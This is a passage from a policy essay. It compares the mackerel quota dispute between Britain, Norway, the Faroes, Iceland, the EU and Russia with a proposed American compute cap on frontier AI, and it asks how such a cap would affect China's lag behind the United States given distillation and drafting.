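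The EU proposed following that advice at the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which manages fishing in the region's international waters. Most members opposed the proposal, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). A month later, Britain, Norway, the Faroes and Iceland made their own deal, set out in the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025). They set a total catch limit 71% above the advised level and gave themselves 79.45% of that total. Each may exceed its quota by up to 10% and have the excess deducted the next year. The deal runs through 2028, after which any of them can leave with 12 months' notice.

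In Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*, the EU's fishing industry complains angrily that countries which had set themselves inflated quotas for years now had large shares as a result, and that the remaining fifth was too small to cover the EU's claim. Mairi Gougeon, the Scottish minister responsible, defended the deal in World Fishing, saying it held the coastal states to about 107.5% of the total, compared with almost 118% without it.

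Both sides have a point. Four governments that had been overfishing agreed to fish less, with a total 48% below the one for 2025. But 107.5% of 299,010 tonnes is about 321,000 tonnes, still 84% more than the scientists advised. The industry's complaint also points to a risk in basing compute quotas on past use.

Russia was not part of the deal and set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026. The European Commission calls this 22.5% of the total allowable catch, but SeafoodSource's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing* points out that NEAFC had never agreed on a total for that year. The percentage is roughly right if the total is the four countries' own figure of 299,010 tonnes. Russia's quota and Gougeon's estimate for the coastal states add up to more than twice the catch that scientists advised.

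In June the other NEAFC members limited Russia to 1,495 tonnes in international waters. They also banned their own vessels from refuelling Russian boats that exceeded the limit or taking fish from them at sea (PerishableNews, *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel*, 2026). The EU, Britain and Iceland also closed their ports to boats carrying more than that amount. By late August the EU had already turned some away, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The Commission admits the measures aren't enough to stop the fishing. Russian vessels transfer fish at sea in the area more than 100 times a year without proper monitoring.

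ICES recommended a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, about double its advice for 2026. Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, reports that the spawning stock is now above the precautionary limit, while Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* says it has passed the "critical biological threshold". These could be different thresholds, since ICES also uses a safer level of 4.12 million tonnes. One year of lower quotas probably can't explain so large a change, and estimates of fish stocks often change with new survey results.

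All six coastal parties accepted that figure in October but again failed to agree on shares, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. NEAFC then adopted the same total by majority vote and set aside 1,765 tonnes for Russia, with sanctions if it catches more. Russia voted against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*.

The Faroes still trade quota with Russia. *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027 under new* (Local.fo, 2026) reports that they granted Russia 4,959 tonnes of mackerel for 2027, almost three times the NEAFC allowance, in exchange for cod and haddock that Faroese boats can catch in Russian waters. The grant doesn't raise the total if the mackerel comes out of the Faroes' own quota. The Faroes do bar two Russian shipping companies from their ports, but a country will find it hard to isolate an outsider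 over mackerel if it depends on that outsider for cod.

Governments announce their quotas in public and everyone can add them up, so slow detection can't explain this dispute. The governments never agreed on what each was entitled to, so each could consider its own quota fair and the others' cheating. Overfishing also brought little punishment. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable seafood, withdrew its label from the region's mackerel, blue whiting and herring. According to Fishnews, the council estimates that catches of the three exceeded the advice by about 7.5 million tonnes over the past decade.

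Good enforcement at home doesn't stop rivals abroad from racing ahead. An Icelandic boat can keep exactly to its quota and still contribute to overfishing if Iceland's national quota is too high. Similarly, an American compute scheme could have accurate logs, independent auditors and large fines, and still fail to slow the development of the most advanced AI if developers elsewhere carried on.

### Would a US slowdown hand China the lead?

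An American cap could slow Chinese developers too, because they can't copy a model that American developers haven't built. The usual objection to a cap is that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed and eventually overtake American ones. That reasoning fits mackerel fishing, where Russia can catch a tonne that Norway leaves in the sea.

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. It also says Chinese developers benefit from following, which it calls drafting, after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy last year's training data cheaply, learn which methods work, or steal secrets.

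The main estimate, from the Institute for Progress, is that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers can make up about half of it through distillation. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than that.

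How much a cap shrinks the American lead depends on how much of China's progress comes from following the United States. Suppose China is seven months behind and an American cap halves the speed of progress, so that the American frontier moves forward six months in a year instead of twelve. If China needs nothing from the United States, it moves forward the full twelve months and ends the year one month behind. If half of its progress depends on following, it moves forward nine months and ends the year four months behind. If all of its progress does, the gap stays at seven months. The middle case seems the most plausible, though "half" is a guess. Even in that case, a second year of the same cap would reduce the lead to about a month.

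ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs such as compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not erase it. It is more optimistic about rules that delay the release of finished models, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy new models while American developers kept working. Such delays would protect the lead but wouldn't slow the research that a compute quota is meant to limit. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about pacing development, adding that a slowdown would leave worse algorithms for Chinese companies to steal.

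Evidence on distillation is scarce, and the estimates are uncertain by months when the American lead is itself only months. American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind at first, but its progress will also depend less on American models, so an American slowdown will do less to slow it.

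Some people also think Chinese developers make up for having fewer chips by using them more efficiently. ChinaTalk doesn't find this convincing, since companies with more compute can run more experiments and should find more improvements. That is reasonable on average, but a cap on research compute would remove part of that advantage.

A lead could also become more valuable. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research a great deal, a developer that reaches that point a month early might quickly get much further ahead. A four-month lead would then be a thin margin for a government that thought losing it would be a disaster. A supporter of pacing would answer that an unchecked race is also most dangerous at that point. People who share this forecast still disagree about whether to fear a rival or an accident more.

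Some work would also move to uncapped companies closer to home. A developer that has to cut its research will have spare chips, and if it can't use them to serve customers, it may rent them to a company outside the cap. Extending the cap to rented chips would address this inside the United States, and the November export rule addresses part of it abroad.

Leicht thinks the American lead is large enough, and events alarming enough, that members of Congress no longer treat competition with China as a sufficient reason to do nothing. He may be right about Congress, but the effect of a cap on the lead is a separate question. The AI Futures Project would start with domestic rules and turn them into an international agreement as early as possible, which seems sensible if the lead shrinks a little every month.

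An American cap could also include a way out, such as a rule that raises the cap if the measured American lead falls below four months. Regulators would have to allow for delay, because estimates based on public releases would miss a Chinese model that its developer hadn't released. They would also need to act faster than the mackerel deal's 12 months' notice, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead.
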